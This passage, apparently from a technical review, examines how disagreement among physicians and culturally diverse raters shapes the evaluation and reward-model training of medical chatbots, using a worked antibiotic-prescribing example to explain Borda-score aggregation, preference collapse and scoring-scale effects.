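Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. The 95% confidence interval for the medical uncertainty odds ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect is still possible. The categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

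National norms could still contribute to the disagreement despite this result. One would expect custom to matter most where evidence is lacking, but doctors who follow a norm often don't regard the question as uncertain. In the cough example, doctors in both the restrictive and the prescribing country would call the case straightforward. National norms could also affect judgements when information is missing. If a question doesn't mention where the user lives, a rater may picture a patient in her own clinic, with the drugs and waiting times she is used to. The categories don't record which facts were missing, so this remains a guess.

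If that guess is right, telling raters about the setting should help them agree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an international panel that had this information, although it rated visit notes by Kenyan clinicians, not AI answers. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, were testing an AI tool that warns clinicians about possible errors. They asked 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the notes. The researchers told the physicians that the visits took place in Kenya and what resources the clinics had, trained them by video call, and gave them an agreed example of each score.

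Two physicians rated each of 1,387 visits. The study used Fleiss's kappa to measure how well they agreed on whether a note contained a clinically meaningful error. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. It ranged from 0.22 for errors in treatment to 0.29 for errors in choosing tests, so the panel agreed only modestly even with the setting specified. These figures pool Kenyan and foreign physicians, so they can't show whether the Kenyans agreed better with one another. Some clinicians who used the tool noticed a mismatch and asked for it to follow Kenyan guidelines.

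### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Large panels measure how much physicians disagree but rarely record why. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) instead studied three psychiatrists closely. The team wrote messages from invented users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, and collected 360 answers from four language models. After a 90-minute practice session with the rubric, each psychiatrist rated every answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

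The study mainly measures reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers. For a single rater, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the factor, and by convention anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to 0.22 to 0.56.

The team then interviewed the psychiatrists and concluded that they had three different clinical philosophies.

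| | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| Main concern | Whether the answer could hurt someone | Whether the user will go on to seek help | Whether the answer suits the user's culture and circumstances |
| Specialty | Child and adolescent | Adult | Both |
| Clinical experience | 4 years | 13 years | 8 years |
| Correlation between ratings for empathy and for boundaries | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

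Reliability was lowest for the "boundaries" factor, which concerns how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI system and when to see a professional. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Of the 170 answers that A rated 4, C rated 163 as 2. In the interview, C said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. C thought this reminder essential because an AI system can't determine how isolated a user is or what help is within reach. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

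Jafari and colleagues present this as a conflict of values that training would not remove. They may be right, but the rubric could also have contributed. It requires a "clear role statement" for a 4 and describes a 2 as having no disclaimer, so C may have read it more literally than A did. The interviews also took place after the ratings, and people can come up with principles to explain choices they made by instinct.

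The reliability figures don't separate strictness from norm differences either. This intraclass correlation falls whenever one rater scores lower than another, even if both rank the answers identically. The study also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20 for boundaries and interprets this as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But alpha can be negative without opposite rankings. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be close to −1, although neither had ranked any answer above another.

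Other results are harder to explain by strictness. B's ratings for empathy and boundaries rose and fell together, while C's were almost unrelated. C, the strictest on boundaries, gave the highest scores of the three for severity and likelihood of harm (4.73 and 4.78). Jafari and colleagues take these scores to mean that C saw the most harm, but in their published rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If C followed the rubric, C was the most lenient of the three on harm, and no fixed adjustment for strictness would turn C's ratings into A's.

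The psychiatrists also disagreed more about answers to suicidal users than about answers concerning ADHD. On average, each rating differed from the mean of their three ratings by 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD. The gap is modest, but the raters were least consistent in some of the cases where a bad answer could do the most damage.

These results cannot show an effect of country, because all three psychiatrists trained in the United States. Adding one psychiatrist from Norway would not have solved the problem. If she rated the answers differently, the reason could be her country, specialty, experience, views on AI or temperament. To separate these, a study needs several raters from each country, so that it can compare the differences between countries with the differences within them. The three psychiatrists do show how widely raters from one country can differ.

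### Dilemmas that divide American physicians

Larger American panels disagree as well. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 practising US physicians compared pairs of AI answers to questions that doctors had asked in their work. Physicians who judged the same pair agreed between 74% and 77% of the time, depending on the quality they were judging, such as accuracy or completeness. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time. The tasks were different, and the physicians could declare a tie, but medical training doesn't seem to have made them agree much more often.

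In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) looked for disagreements about values. They built VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas. Each describes a patient and offers two medically reasonable but incompatible recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. Either choice trades off some of the four principles that medical ethicists commonly use: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). Physicians reviewed 110 draft cases and rejected 60.

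A panel of 25 US-based physicians then chose a recommendation in every case. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.244, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option got more than 70% of the votes. The median split was 18 to 7. The researchers designed the cases to be contentious, so these figures don't measure how often physicians disagree in ordinary practice.

The results do suggest that physicians bring lasting priorities to such choices. The researchers estimated how much weight each physician gave to the four principles across all 50 cases. The weights were unequal to a statistically significant degree for 11 of the 25 physicians, whereas chance alone would produce one or two such results. The panel gave the most weight to autonomy, about 44%. A physician who consistently favours autonomy will rank some pairs of recommendations differently from a colleague who consistently favours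 avoiding harm. This is a difference in norms between individuals rather than countries.

Language models behaved differently from the panel. Chandak and colleagues put each dilemma to 12 models ten times. In the median case, 11 of the 12 gave the same recommendation all ten times. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most. In their explanations, they usually mentioned principles on both sides before choosing one recommendation. Rewording a case changed fewer than 9% of decisions in the three models that the researchers tested for this, but reversing the values at stake changed 23%, so the models were responding to the content.

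Most models' priorities fell within the range of the individual physicians' priorities. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, fell outside it and gave autonomy a weight of only 6–13%. A physician may also have unusual priorities, but a patient can ask another physician for a second opinion. A chatbot gives the same recommendation to everyone who describes the same case.

Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern on a more routine task. In a 2017 survey, 137 primary care physicians had rated which preventive services they would discuss with two invented patients. The researchers had seven language models answer the same survey in the role of 137 similar physicians. The models' choices matched the physicians' 94% of the time for services where at least three-quarters of the physicians agreed about whether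 to prioritise them, but 21% of the time where opinion was more divided. When time was short, 38% of the physicians would still have prioritised advice on diet, exercise or weight, compared with 9% of the simulated physicians.

Training could explain this consistency if it magnifies small differences in score, as it did in the cough example. But neither study examined how developers trained the models, so the consistency may have other causes.

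There is little evidence comparing clinicians by country. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) asked medical professionals whether an AI system should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it. In the United States, 57% favoured adapting it, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. The survey asked about policy and not about particular answers, but it suggests that a developer would get different instructions depending on which country's doctors it consulted. Language models asked to respond as medical professionals from the three countries did not show this variation.

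### Lay raters from different cultures

Researchers have compared lay raters across countries more thoroughly. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, published by Google DeepMind in July 2026, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo reanalyzed existing data to find out whether raters from different cultures judge the safety of the same material differently, and whether age, gender and ethnicity could explain the differences. They found 1,062 candidate papers, but only eight datasets recorded both where the raters came from and their demographic details.

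The researchers grouped countries by shared values, using the zones of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which is based on the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values. They then estimated how much of the variation between raters their zones explained, before and after controlling for demographics.

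| Dataset | What the raters judged | Share explained by zone, before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI images | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| D3 | Offensive text | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| Severity | How serious harmful topics are | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| DIVE | Safety of AI images | 2.6% | None |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 1.7% (not significant) | 2.1% (not significant) |
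| PRISM | Raters' own chatbot conversations | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| CREHate | Toxic text | 0.4% (not significant) | 1.1% |

With the controls included, zone still had a statistically significant effect in six of the eight datasets, and the average share fell only slightly, from 5.1% to 4.6%. In DIVE, however, demographics accounted for the whole effect.

The average depends heavily on CulturalFrames and would be 2.7% without it. Raters from each culture in that dataset judged a different set of images, so differences between the images may explain some of the apparent difference between raters. PRISM has a similar problem because each rater judged conversations they had started. CulturalFrames and D3 also lack data on ethnicity. Four of the six datasets with all three controls still show an effect of culture. NLPositionality was unlikely to show one because 97% of its raters came from a single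 zone.

The most convincing evidence comes from DICES-990, D3, Severity and CREHate, where people from several countries judged the same items. In these four, culture explains 1% to 7% of the variation between raters after controls. So a cultural effect remains, but it is small compared with the differences between individuals.

These percentages have the same limitation as the physician share in HealthBench. They measure only whether people from one zone give higher ratings on average, which is a difference in strictness. If two zones objected equally often but to different items, their averages would match and the analysis would find no difference between them.

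Saakyan and colleagues therefore also looked at individual items. They divided the map into four quadrants and counted the items that a majority of raters would probably judge unsafe in exactly one quadrant. These made up 11–14% of the items in most of the datasets, but 3% in Severity. One example is an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

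Strictness alone can't explain this pattern, because then only the strictest quadrant would ever object on its own. In D3, raters from traditional, survival-oriented countries were alone in objecting to 289 items, but raters from secular, self-expressive countries, at the opposite corner of the map, were alone in objecting to 126. Some of these results must be chance, because the method accepts as few as three raters per quadrant. With a stricter threshold, the share of items that only one quadrant objected to falls to about 3% across the datasets.

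It is unclear how far these findings apply to doctors. Doctors in different countries learn much of the same science, so their training might make them more alike than the general populations of those countries. Training might also create differences that a map of general values doesn't show. Britain and the United States are both in the map's English-speaking zone, yet their psychiatrists diagnosed some of the same taped patients very differently.

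## What does a reward model learn from pooled comparisons?

Suppose 55% of a pool's raters are doctors from the restrictive country in the cough example. They rank N (no antibiotic) first, D (a delayed prescription) second and P (an antibiotic now) last. The other 45% are doctors from the delaying country, who rank D first, P second and N last. Every doctor follows the local norm every time, so any disagreement between raters comes from the difference in norms and not from random error.

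When the doctors compare the answers in pairs, 55% prefer N to D, 55% prefer N to P, and all of them prefer D to P. A Bradley–Terry model trained on these comparisons gives D the highest score, even though a majority of the doctors prefer N to each of the other answers.

### How the compromise answer wins

If the doctors compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0 for D (an arbitrary starting point), −0.53 for N and −1.52 for P. The scores make these predictions:

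| Comparison | Share in the data | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| N beats D | 55% | 37% |
| N beats P | 55% | 73% |
| D beats P | 100% | 82% |

The predicted percentages are wrong for every pair, and the predicted winner between N and D is wrong too. This happens because three scores have only two independent gaps, which must account for three percentages. From the N–D comparisons alone, N would score 0.20 higher than D. But D beats P every time, which pushes D's score far above P's, while N beats P only 55% of the time, which keeps N's score close to P's. The best fit therefore puts N between D and P.

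However, the scores predict each answer's average win rate exactly, which is not a coincidence. In the data, D wins 45% of its comparisons with N and all of its comparisons with P, an average of 72.5%. The scores predict 63% and 82%, which also average 72.5%. The averages for N (55%) and P (22.5%) match too. These averages are the answers' Borda scores.

### The Borda theorem

Take a single prompt. Let q(z) be the share of answer z among the candidates from which the developer draws pairs, and let P(y ≻ z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z. The Borda score of y is

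$$B(y)=\sum_z q(z)\,P(y\succ z)$$

where a comparison of an answer with itself counts as a tie, or ½. (The percentages above leave these ties out. When all candidates are equally common, including them doesn't change the order.) Now assume that the developer has unlimited comparisons and that the reward model can give each answer any score, whatever the scores of the others. The theorem says that the Bradley–Terry scores then rank the answers in exactly the same order as the Borda scores.

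The proof is short. Write σ(t) for 1/(1 + e^−t), so that the predicted chance of y beating z is σ(r(y) − r(z)). Training minimises the loss

$$L(r)=-\sum_{y,z} q(y)\,q(z)\,P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each answer's score must be zero:

$$q(y)\sum_z q(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)-P(y\succ z)\Big]=0$$

Moving the second term to the other side gives

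$$B(y)=\sum_z q(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

The left side is the answer's actual average win rate, and the right side is the rate the scores predict. This gives B(y) = f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of q(z)σ(t − r(z)) over all candidates z. Since f is the same for every answer and always increases with t, one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

The argument holds only if the loss has a minimum at finite scores. If all raters rank the answers identically, the fit keeps improving as the gaps between scores grow, so no minimum exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues solve this by adding a small penalty on large scores. They prove that the ranking still matches the Borda count when raters compare all pairs equally often.

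The result is much older than reward models. The voting rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who described it in the 18th century. Ernst Zermelo published the key equation in 1929, in a paper on calculating tournament results. According to Halpern and colleagues, Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, all assuming that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Anderson and colleagues came closest to the modern statement in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for human feedback in 2023, with hidden context as the source of the disagreement.

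### An average of ranks

When each rater has a consistent ranking and all answers are equally common, the Borda score is easier to calculate. With three answers, each rater gives 1 point to her first choice, ½ to her second and 0 to her last, and an answer's Borda score is the average number of points it gets. N gets 1 point from 55% of the doctors and 0 from the rest, so its score is 0.55. D gets ½ from 55% and 1 from 45%, which averages to 0.725. P scores 0.225. The reward model therefore learns an average of the raters' ranks, not of how good they think the answers are.

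D wins because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues say the rule favours breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and they note the classic criticism that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. The outcome is defensible here because every doctor gets a first or second choice, whereas N would give 45% of them their last. But the calculation doesn't depend on which answer is best for the patient, and if one country's norm is right and the other's is wrong, a compromise may be wrong too.

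Ranks also make the result depend on opinions that seem irrelevant. Suppose the doctors from the delaying country still put D first but preferred N to P. N's Borda score would rise to 0.775 and N would win, even though nobody had changed their mind about N and D.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. A doctor from the restrictive country can help N by claiming to prefer P to D. If just over 35% of the pool did this (about two-thirds of the restrictive country's doctors), D's score would fall below 0.55 and N would win. They would need to coordinate and to know roughly how the other doctors were voting, which is unlikely among paid raters who never meet. It seems more plausible among users of a public chatbot who share a cause.

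### Which answers the raters see

P is nobody's first choice, but it determines whether N or D wins. With self-comparisons counted as ties, the difference between their Borda scores is

$$B(N)-B(D)=0.05\,\big(1-q(P)\big)-0.45\,q(P)=0.05-0.5\,q(P)$$

N leads if P makes up less than 10% of the candidates, and D leads if P makes up more. This holds however the remaining candidates are split between N and D. D beats P every time, while N beats P only 55% of the time, so each extra comparison with P helps D more than N.

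A developer could cross this threshold without noticing. If a filter removed most answers that recommend immediate antibiotics before the doctors saw them, the reward model would switch from D to N, even though the doctors and their norms had not changed. Adding paraphrases can also change the winner. With one version of P among 20 candidates, P's share is 5% and N wins. Adding three rewordings of P raises its share to 4 in 23, or 17%, and D wins.

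Halpern and colleagues consider such near-duplicates especially likely with language models, which often express the same few answers in many wordings. The number of versions of each answer in the data then depends as much on how the developer sampled them as on what anyone prefers. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, who give less weight to answers with many close neighbours, so that adding another near-copy barely changes the scores. The developer still has to define "close". A measure based on wording could treat N and D as copies if they differ by only a sentence about when to fill a prescription, even though they express different norms.

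The candidates usually come from the language model that the developer is training, so the outcome also depends on how often that model suggests each treatment. If it rarely suggests immediate antibiotics, the doctors will rarely see P and the reward model will favour N. If it often suggests them, the same doctors' comparisons will produce a reward model that favours D. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training would avoid this dependence here, and N would win in both cases.

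### From scores to advice

Now suppose the doctors see only N and P, with no compromise answer, and N wins 55% of the comparisons. The scores fit the data exactly, with N ahead by ln(55/45), or 0.20. The majority's standard scores higher, and the small gap still reflects how narrow the majority was.

The last training step can magnify this narrow majority, as it did the 60–40 split in the earlier example. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, setting β (the tilt strength) to 1 reproduces the doctors' 55%, while setting it to 10 raises N's share to 88%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe an extreme case in which the language model always gives the answer that 51% of raters prefer, because training maximises the score without any penalty for moving away from the original model. They call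 the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse".

The starting point matters too. For the same 55–45 split, the chance that the chatbot gives N rather than P is:

| Chance of N before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 45% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% |

In the first row, the chatbot gives the minority's preferred answer more than half the time, even at a strength of 10. N would reach half at a strength of about 11. The reward model has learned the majority's order in all these cases, but the advice can differ completely.

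Xiao and colleagues found that very uneven starting points are common. They sampled pairs of answers from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the model was far more likely to produce one answer than the other, while the reward models' preferences between the same answers were much more moderate. Length is one likely cause. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive words or word fragments, so longer answers tend to be much less probable. But the finding concerns individual texts. Thousands of texts can give the same advice, so the total probabilities of advising for and against antibiotics may be far more balanced than those of two individual answers.

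The team's remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so the language model's ideal behaviour matches the reward model's predicted shares. The first version made OPT-1.3B produce largely meaningless text. A second version applied the new term only to answers that were plausible under the original model. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

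Matching the shares is a questionable goal for medical advice, because two patients with the same cough would get different recommendations by chance. A chatbot can also match the reward model without matching the raters. If it starts out equally likely to give each of the three answers and the tilt strength is 1, the scores of 0, −0.53 and −1.52 lead it to give D 55% of the time, N 33% and P 12%. About one patient in eight would then get P, which no doctor in the pool ranked first. At a strength of 10, the chatbot gives D more than 99% of the time, although most of the doctors prefer N to D.

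### Majorities that form a cycle

In some pools, no answer beats all the others. If three equal groups of raters have the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then two-thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each rater is consistent.

Each answer ranks first with one group, second with another and last with the third, so all three Borda scores are 0.5 and the reward model scores the answers equally. It predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, although raters prefer one answer in each pair by two to one. As with any tie, the chatbot's choice then comes from its earlier training.

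Such a cycle is unlikely for the cough. Suppose no doctor ranks the delayed prescription (D) last. Any doctor who prefers N to D must then rank P last, so a majority that prefers N to D also prefers N to P, which rules out a cycle. The same reasoning applies if a majority prefers P to D. A cycle is possible only if some doctors rank D last, perhaps because they think it confuses patients. Cycles are more plausible when answers differ in several unrelated ways, such as caution, cost and tone.

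Nash learning from human feedback can handle a cycle because it uses the comparisons directly instead of assigning scores. It trains a language model towards a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average. In the three-way cycle, the model would give each answer a third of the time. In the original cough pool, where N beats both rivals, the model would always give N if nothing held it close to the starting model. The same doctors' comparisons therefore produce the majority's answer under Nash learning, but the compromise answer when a reward model assigns scores.

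### What comparisons leave out

Many developers want the chatbot to give the answer that raters value most on average. Pooled comparisons can't reliably identify that answer, because they don't show how strongly each side cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with a two-answer example, which can be applied to N and P. Suppose every doctor values N at 0. In one pool, half the doctors value P at 3 and half at −1, so its average value is 1 and P is the better choice. In another pool, half value P at 1 and half at −3, so its average value is −1 and N is better. Exactly half the doctors choose P in both pools, so a method that uses only their choices can't tell the pools apart and will pick the wrong answer for one of them.

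If the same doctor judged the same pair of answers many times, the developer could estimate the strength of her preference from how often she chose each one. A doctor who barely prefers N will sometimes choose P, whereas one who strongly prefers N almost never will. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, explain why this method fails when each comparison may come from a different person. The Bradley–Terry curve flattens at the extremes, so doubling a preference gap from 3 to 6 raises the chance of choosing the favourite only from 95.3% to 99.8%.

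Suppose 10% of the doctors prefer P by a gap of 6, and the other 90% prefer N by a gap of 0.22. P wins half the comparisons, and its average advantage is 0.4. If instead 10% prefer N by 6 and 90% prefer P by 0.22, P still wins half the comparisons, but its average advantage is −0.4. Giving each answer a spread of scores instead of one could show that doctors disagree, but it could not recover information missing from the comparisons.

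Gölz and colleagues calculate how much this can cost. They assume that each rater values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry model:

$$\Pr(i\text{ prefers }y\text{ to }z)=\sigma\big(\eta\,[u_i(y)-u_i(z)]\big)$$

Here u_i is rater i's value for an answer, and a larger η means more consistent choices. They define a method's "distortion" as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst possible pool. If each rater supplies only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

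$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

When η is 5, a rater who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the better one 99.3% of the time. The formula then gives 2.5, so in the worst pool even the best method achieves about 40% of the highest possible average value.

Nash learning comes close to this limit when η is large. Standard RLHF does worse. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it picks the answer with the highest Borda score, and its distortion grows at least as fast as η, which is about twice the limit. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with η. These are worst-case bounds, and a typical pool may lose much less.

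Comparisons can also fail to distinguish a compromise answer from a divisive one. If half the doctors rank N > D > P and half rank P > D > N, D is everyone's second choice. If instead half rank D > N > P and half rank P > N > D, D is the first choice of half the doctors and the last choice of the rest. In both pools, every pair splits 50–50, so all three answers get equal scores.

The developer could tell the two pools apart by recording which choices came from the same person, without knowing who that person was. A doctor who prefers N to D also prefers D to P in the first pool, but prefers P to D in the second. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the different types of rater in a pool, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. They add that the time a rater takes to decide can indicate how strong the preference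 is.

### When pooling does recover the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that a reward model can rank answers by their average value across the pool of raters. This holds, apart from some unusual distributions, when raters' personal deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Ordinary random error meets this condition. Differences in strictness don't change the ranking either, since they don't affect comparisons.

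Norm differences break the condition. A doctor who values N more than average is likely to value P less, so the deviations are linked. The deviations may also be large for contested answers and small for a compromise. In a numerical example from the same paper, 60% of raters value answer a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For answer b, 90% of raters value it at 3 and the rest at 1. All raters value answer c at 2.

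| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Wins against the other two | 60% and 60% | 40% and 90% | 40% and 10% |
| Borda score, with ties for self-comparisons | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Answer a has by far the highest average value, and a majority of raters prefers it to each of the other answers. The reward model still ranks b first, because raters prefer b to c so reliably.

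Ranks also ignore how strongly a rater prefers an option. In the example, a rater who values a at 10 has no more influence than one who values it at 4, since both would rank it first. This can hurt a minority with much at stake, like the low-income students who needed information about the Pell Grant. It also limits the influence of a few raters with extreme views, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such raters could be dangerous.

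### Overruling unanimous raters

With free scores, the reward model will at least score y above z if every rater prefers y to z. Any rater who prefers z to a third answer must then also prefer y to that answer. So y does at least as well as z against every other answer and beats z itself, which gives y the higher Borda score.

A real reward model can't set each answer's score independently, because a single network scores every answer to every prompt and changing one score changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied a simple reward model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, where training adjusts only the weights. This resembles training a new final layer on top of a fixed language model. They proved that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other.

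In a small example adapted from theirs, each answer to the cough question has two features: how firmly it discourages antibiotics and how fully it lists warning signs.

| Answer | Discourages antibiotics | Lists warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |

Sixty per cent of the doctors value both features equally and add the two numbers. The other 40% want as little discouragement as possible and ignore the warning signs. All the doctors prefer answer 4 to answer 3.

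Suppose the training data contain only comparisons among answers 1, 2 and 3. The first group ranks them 1, 2, 3 and the second ranks them 3, 2, 1, so the raters split 60–40 on every pair. The best-fitting scores fall by 0.27 from each answer to the next. Discouragement also falls by one point at each step, so a weight of 0.27 on discouragement and zero on warning signs fits the data as well as possible. The reward model therefore scores answer 4 0.27 below answer 3. It has learned about the dispute over antibiotics but not about the warning signs that most of the doctors care about.

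More data on answer 4 would correct this mistake, but the problem can persist even if every rater compares every pair. Ge and colleagues proved this with six answers, three of which are slightly altered copies of the other three. Their proof contains an incorrect number, but Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) say in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that it can be corrected without affecting the result.

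In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) reduced the construction to four answers and attributed the failure to a limit on the total separation between scores. When raters disagree about a pair, any wide gap between its scores contradicts some of them, so the scores stay close together. Most of the limited separation goes to the kinds of comparison that are most common or involve the largest differences between answers. The model can therefore fail to learn a unanimous preference based on a small or unusual difference.

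Unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width whose parameters have a suitable limit. Three raters are enough for the polynomial result, but the number of answers grows with the degree, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. The proofs show that each such model fails on some pool, but they don't show that this happens often with real pools. Commercial reward models are also far larger than these networks and usually learn their features as well as the weights.

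Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often the simple weighted-sum model fails on real rankings. In their data, each person in a group of five ranked four AI-written statements on a debate topic. In samples of 500 such groups, the Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.2% of the pairs on which all five people agreed and 22.7% of the pairs on which only a majority agreed. The 2.2% is a clearer sign of the weighted sum's limits, because even a model with free scores can overrule a majority, as it does with N and D. However, five people can agree by chance more easily than a large pool can. A training method designed to respect both kinds of agreement reduced the figures to 0.4% and 1.7%. All of these rates come from the rankings used for training, so they don't show how well either method handles new answers.

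Choosing different comparisons can also help. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that, under certain assumptions, a weighted-sum model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all kinds of difference between answers evenly and the differences are equal in size. Even then, the model can go against a majority. Real data will never be so balanced, and data from doctors who mostly compared answers about whether to prescribe antibiotics would be especially unbalanced. Adding pairs of answers that differ mainly in other respects, such as the warning signs they list, would make the data more balanced.

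## How do scoring scales, rubrics and rater screening change the result?

In the cough example, 55% of the doctors come from the restrictive country and rank N > D > P, and 45% come from the delaying country and rank D > P > N. Pooled comparisons put D first because no doctor ranks it last. The same doctors can produce a different winner if the developer asks them for scores, takes a majority vote on each pair, removes raters who look unreliable or has the doctors write rubrics.

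### Scores and strength of feeling

If doctors score each answer from 1 to 10 and the developer fits a reward model by minimising the squared error, the model learns each answer's average score. Here are two sets of scores that these doctors could give:

| | N | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1: restrictive country | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Set 1: delaying country | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| **Set 1: average** | 5.75 | 7.45 | 2.35 |
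| Set 2: restrictive country | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Set 2: delaying country | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| **Set 2: average** | 7.65 | 5.25 | 3.70 |

Each doctor ranks the answers in the same order in both sets, so comparisons could not distinguish the sets. Scores also reflect how strongly the doctors feel, so the averages differ. D has the higher average in Set 1, but N has the higher average in Set 2, where the restrictive country's doctors strongly object to D and the other doctors don't much mind N.

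An average is only meaningful if a 7 from one doctor means the same as a 7 from another, and doctors differ in strictness. Strictness doesn't affect a doctor's comparison of two answers. If a doctor takes c points off every answer, the difference between the two scores is (s_N − c) − (s_D − c) = s_N − s_D. Strictness doesn't change the order of the average scores either, as long as every doctor scores every answer. If the delaying country's doctors all scored half a point lower, each average in the table would fall by 0.225, leaving the order unchanged.

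The problem arises when doctors from different countries score different answers. A developer might well give doctors only questions from their own country, because they know the language and the local medicines. Suppose the answers are equally good but one country's doctors score half a point lower. If the language or the name of a medicine reveals the country, the best-fitting reward model will also score that country's answers half a point lower.

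A half-point penalty from one country's stricter raters may do no harm when the chatbot answers a question from that country. If every candidate answer carries the same penalty, the last training step multiplies all their chances by the same factor, and the penalty cancels. It doesn't cancel when the candidates have features associated with different countries. In the European cough study, English doctors mostly prescribed amoxicillin, while Norwegian guidelines favoured an older penicillin. If Norwegian raters were the stricter group and judged only Norwegian questions, a reward model could come to associate the older drug with low scores. Suppose a patient then asks about a chest infection without saying where she lives, and the chatbot has two answers that differ only in which of these drugs they name. A half-point gap favours amoxicillin by 1.6 to 1 at a tilt strength of 1, and by 148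 to 1 at a strength of 10.

Strictness also matters when a developer uses a fixed cut-off, such as training the language model to imitate only answers that score at least 4 out of 5. Most of those answers would be ones rated in the lenient country. Turning scores into comparisons avoids the problem only if both scores in a pair come from the same rater. Otherwise, a poor answer that a lenient doctor scored 7 can rank above a good answer that a strict doctor scored 6.

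### What centring can and can't repair

The usual correction is to centre the scores, which means subtracting each rater's average from each of their scores. A doctor who gives 9, 7 and 2 has an average of 6, so her centred scores are +3, +1 and −4.

When all raters score the same answers, centring doesn't change the ranking, because it subtracts the same total from every answer. It only makes a difference when raters see different answers, and then it relies on those answers being equally good on average. Suppose doctors in a lenient country give the answers for their country an average score of 4.0, and doctors in a strict country give theirs 3.2. Centring sets both averages to zero. But the chatbot's answers may actually be less accurate about medicine in the strict country, in which case centring hides a fault the developer needs to see.

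Doctors from both countries have to score some of the same answers to show how much of the 0.8-point gap comes from strictness and how much from worse answers. If they give the shared answers averages of 4.0 and 3.5, strictness accounts for 0.5 of the gap and worse answers for the remaining 0.3. But doctors from a country where prescribing antibiotics is standard will look strict if the shared answers all advise against antibiotics, and lenient if they all recommend them.

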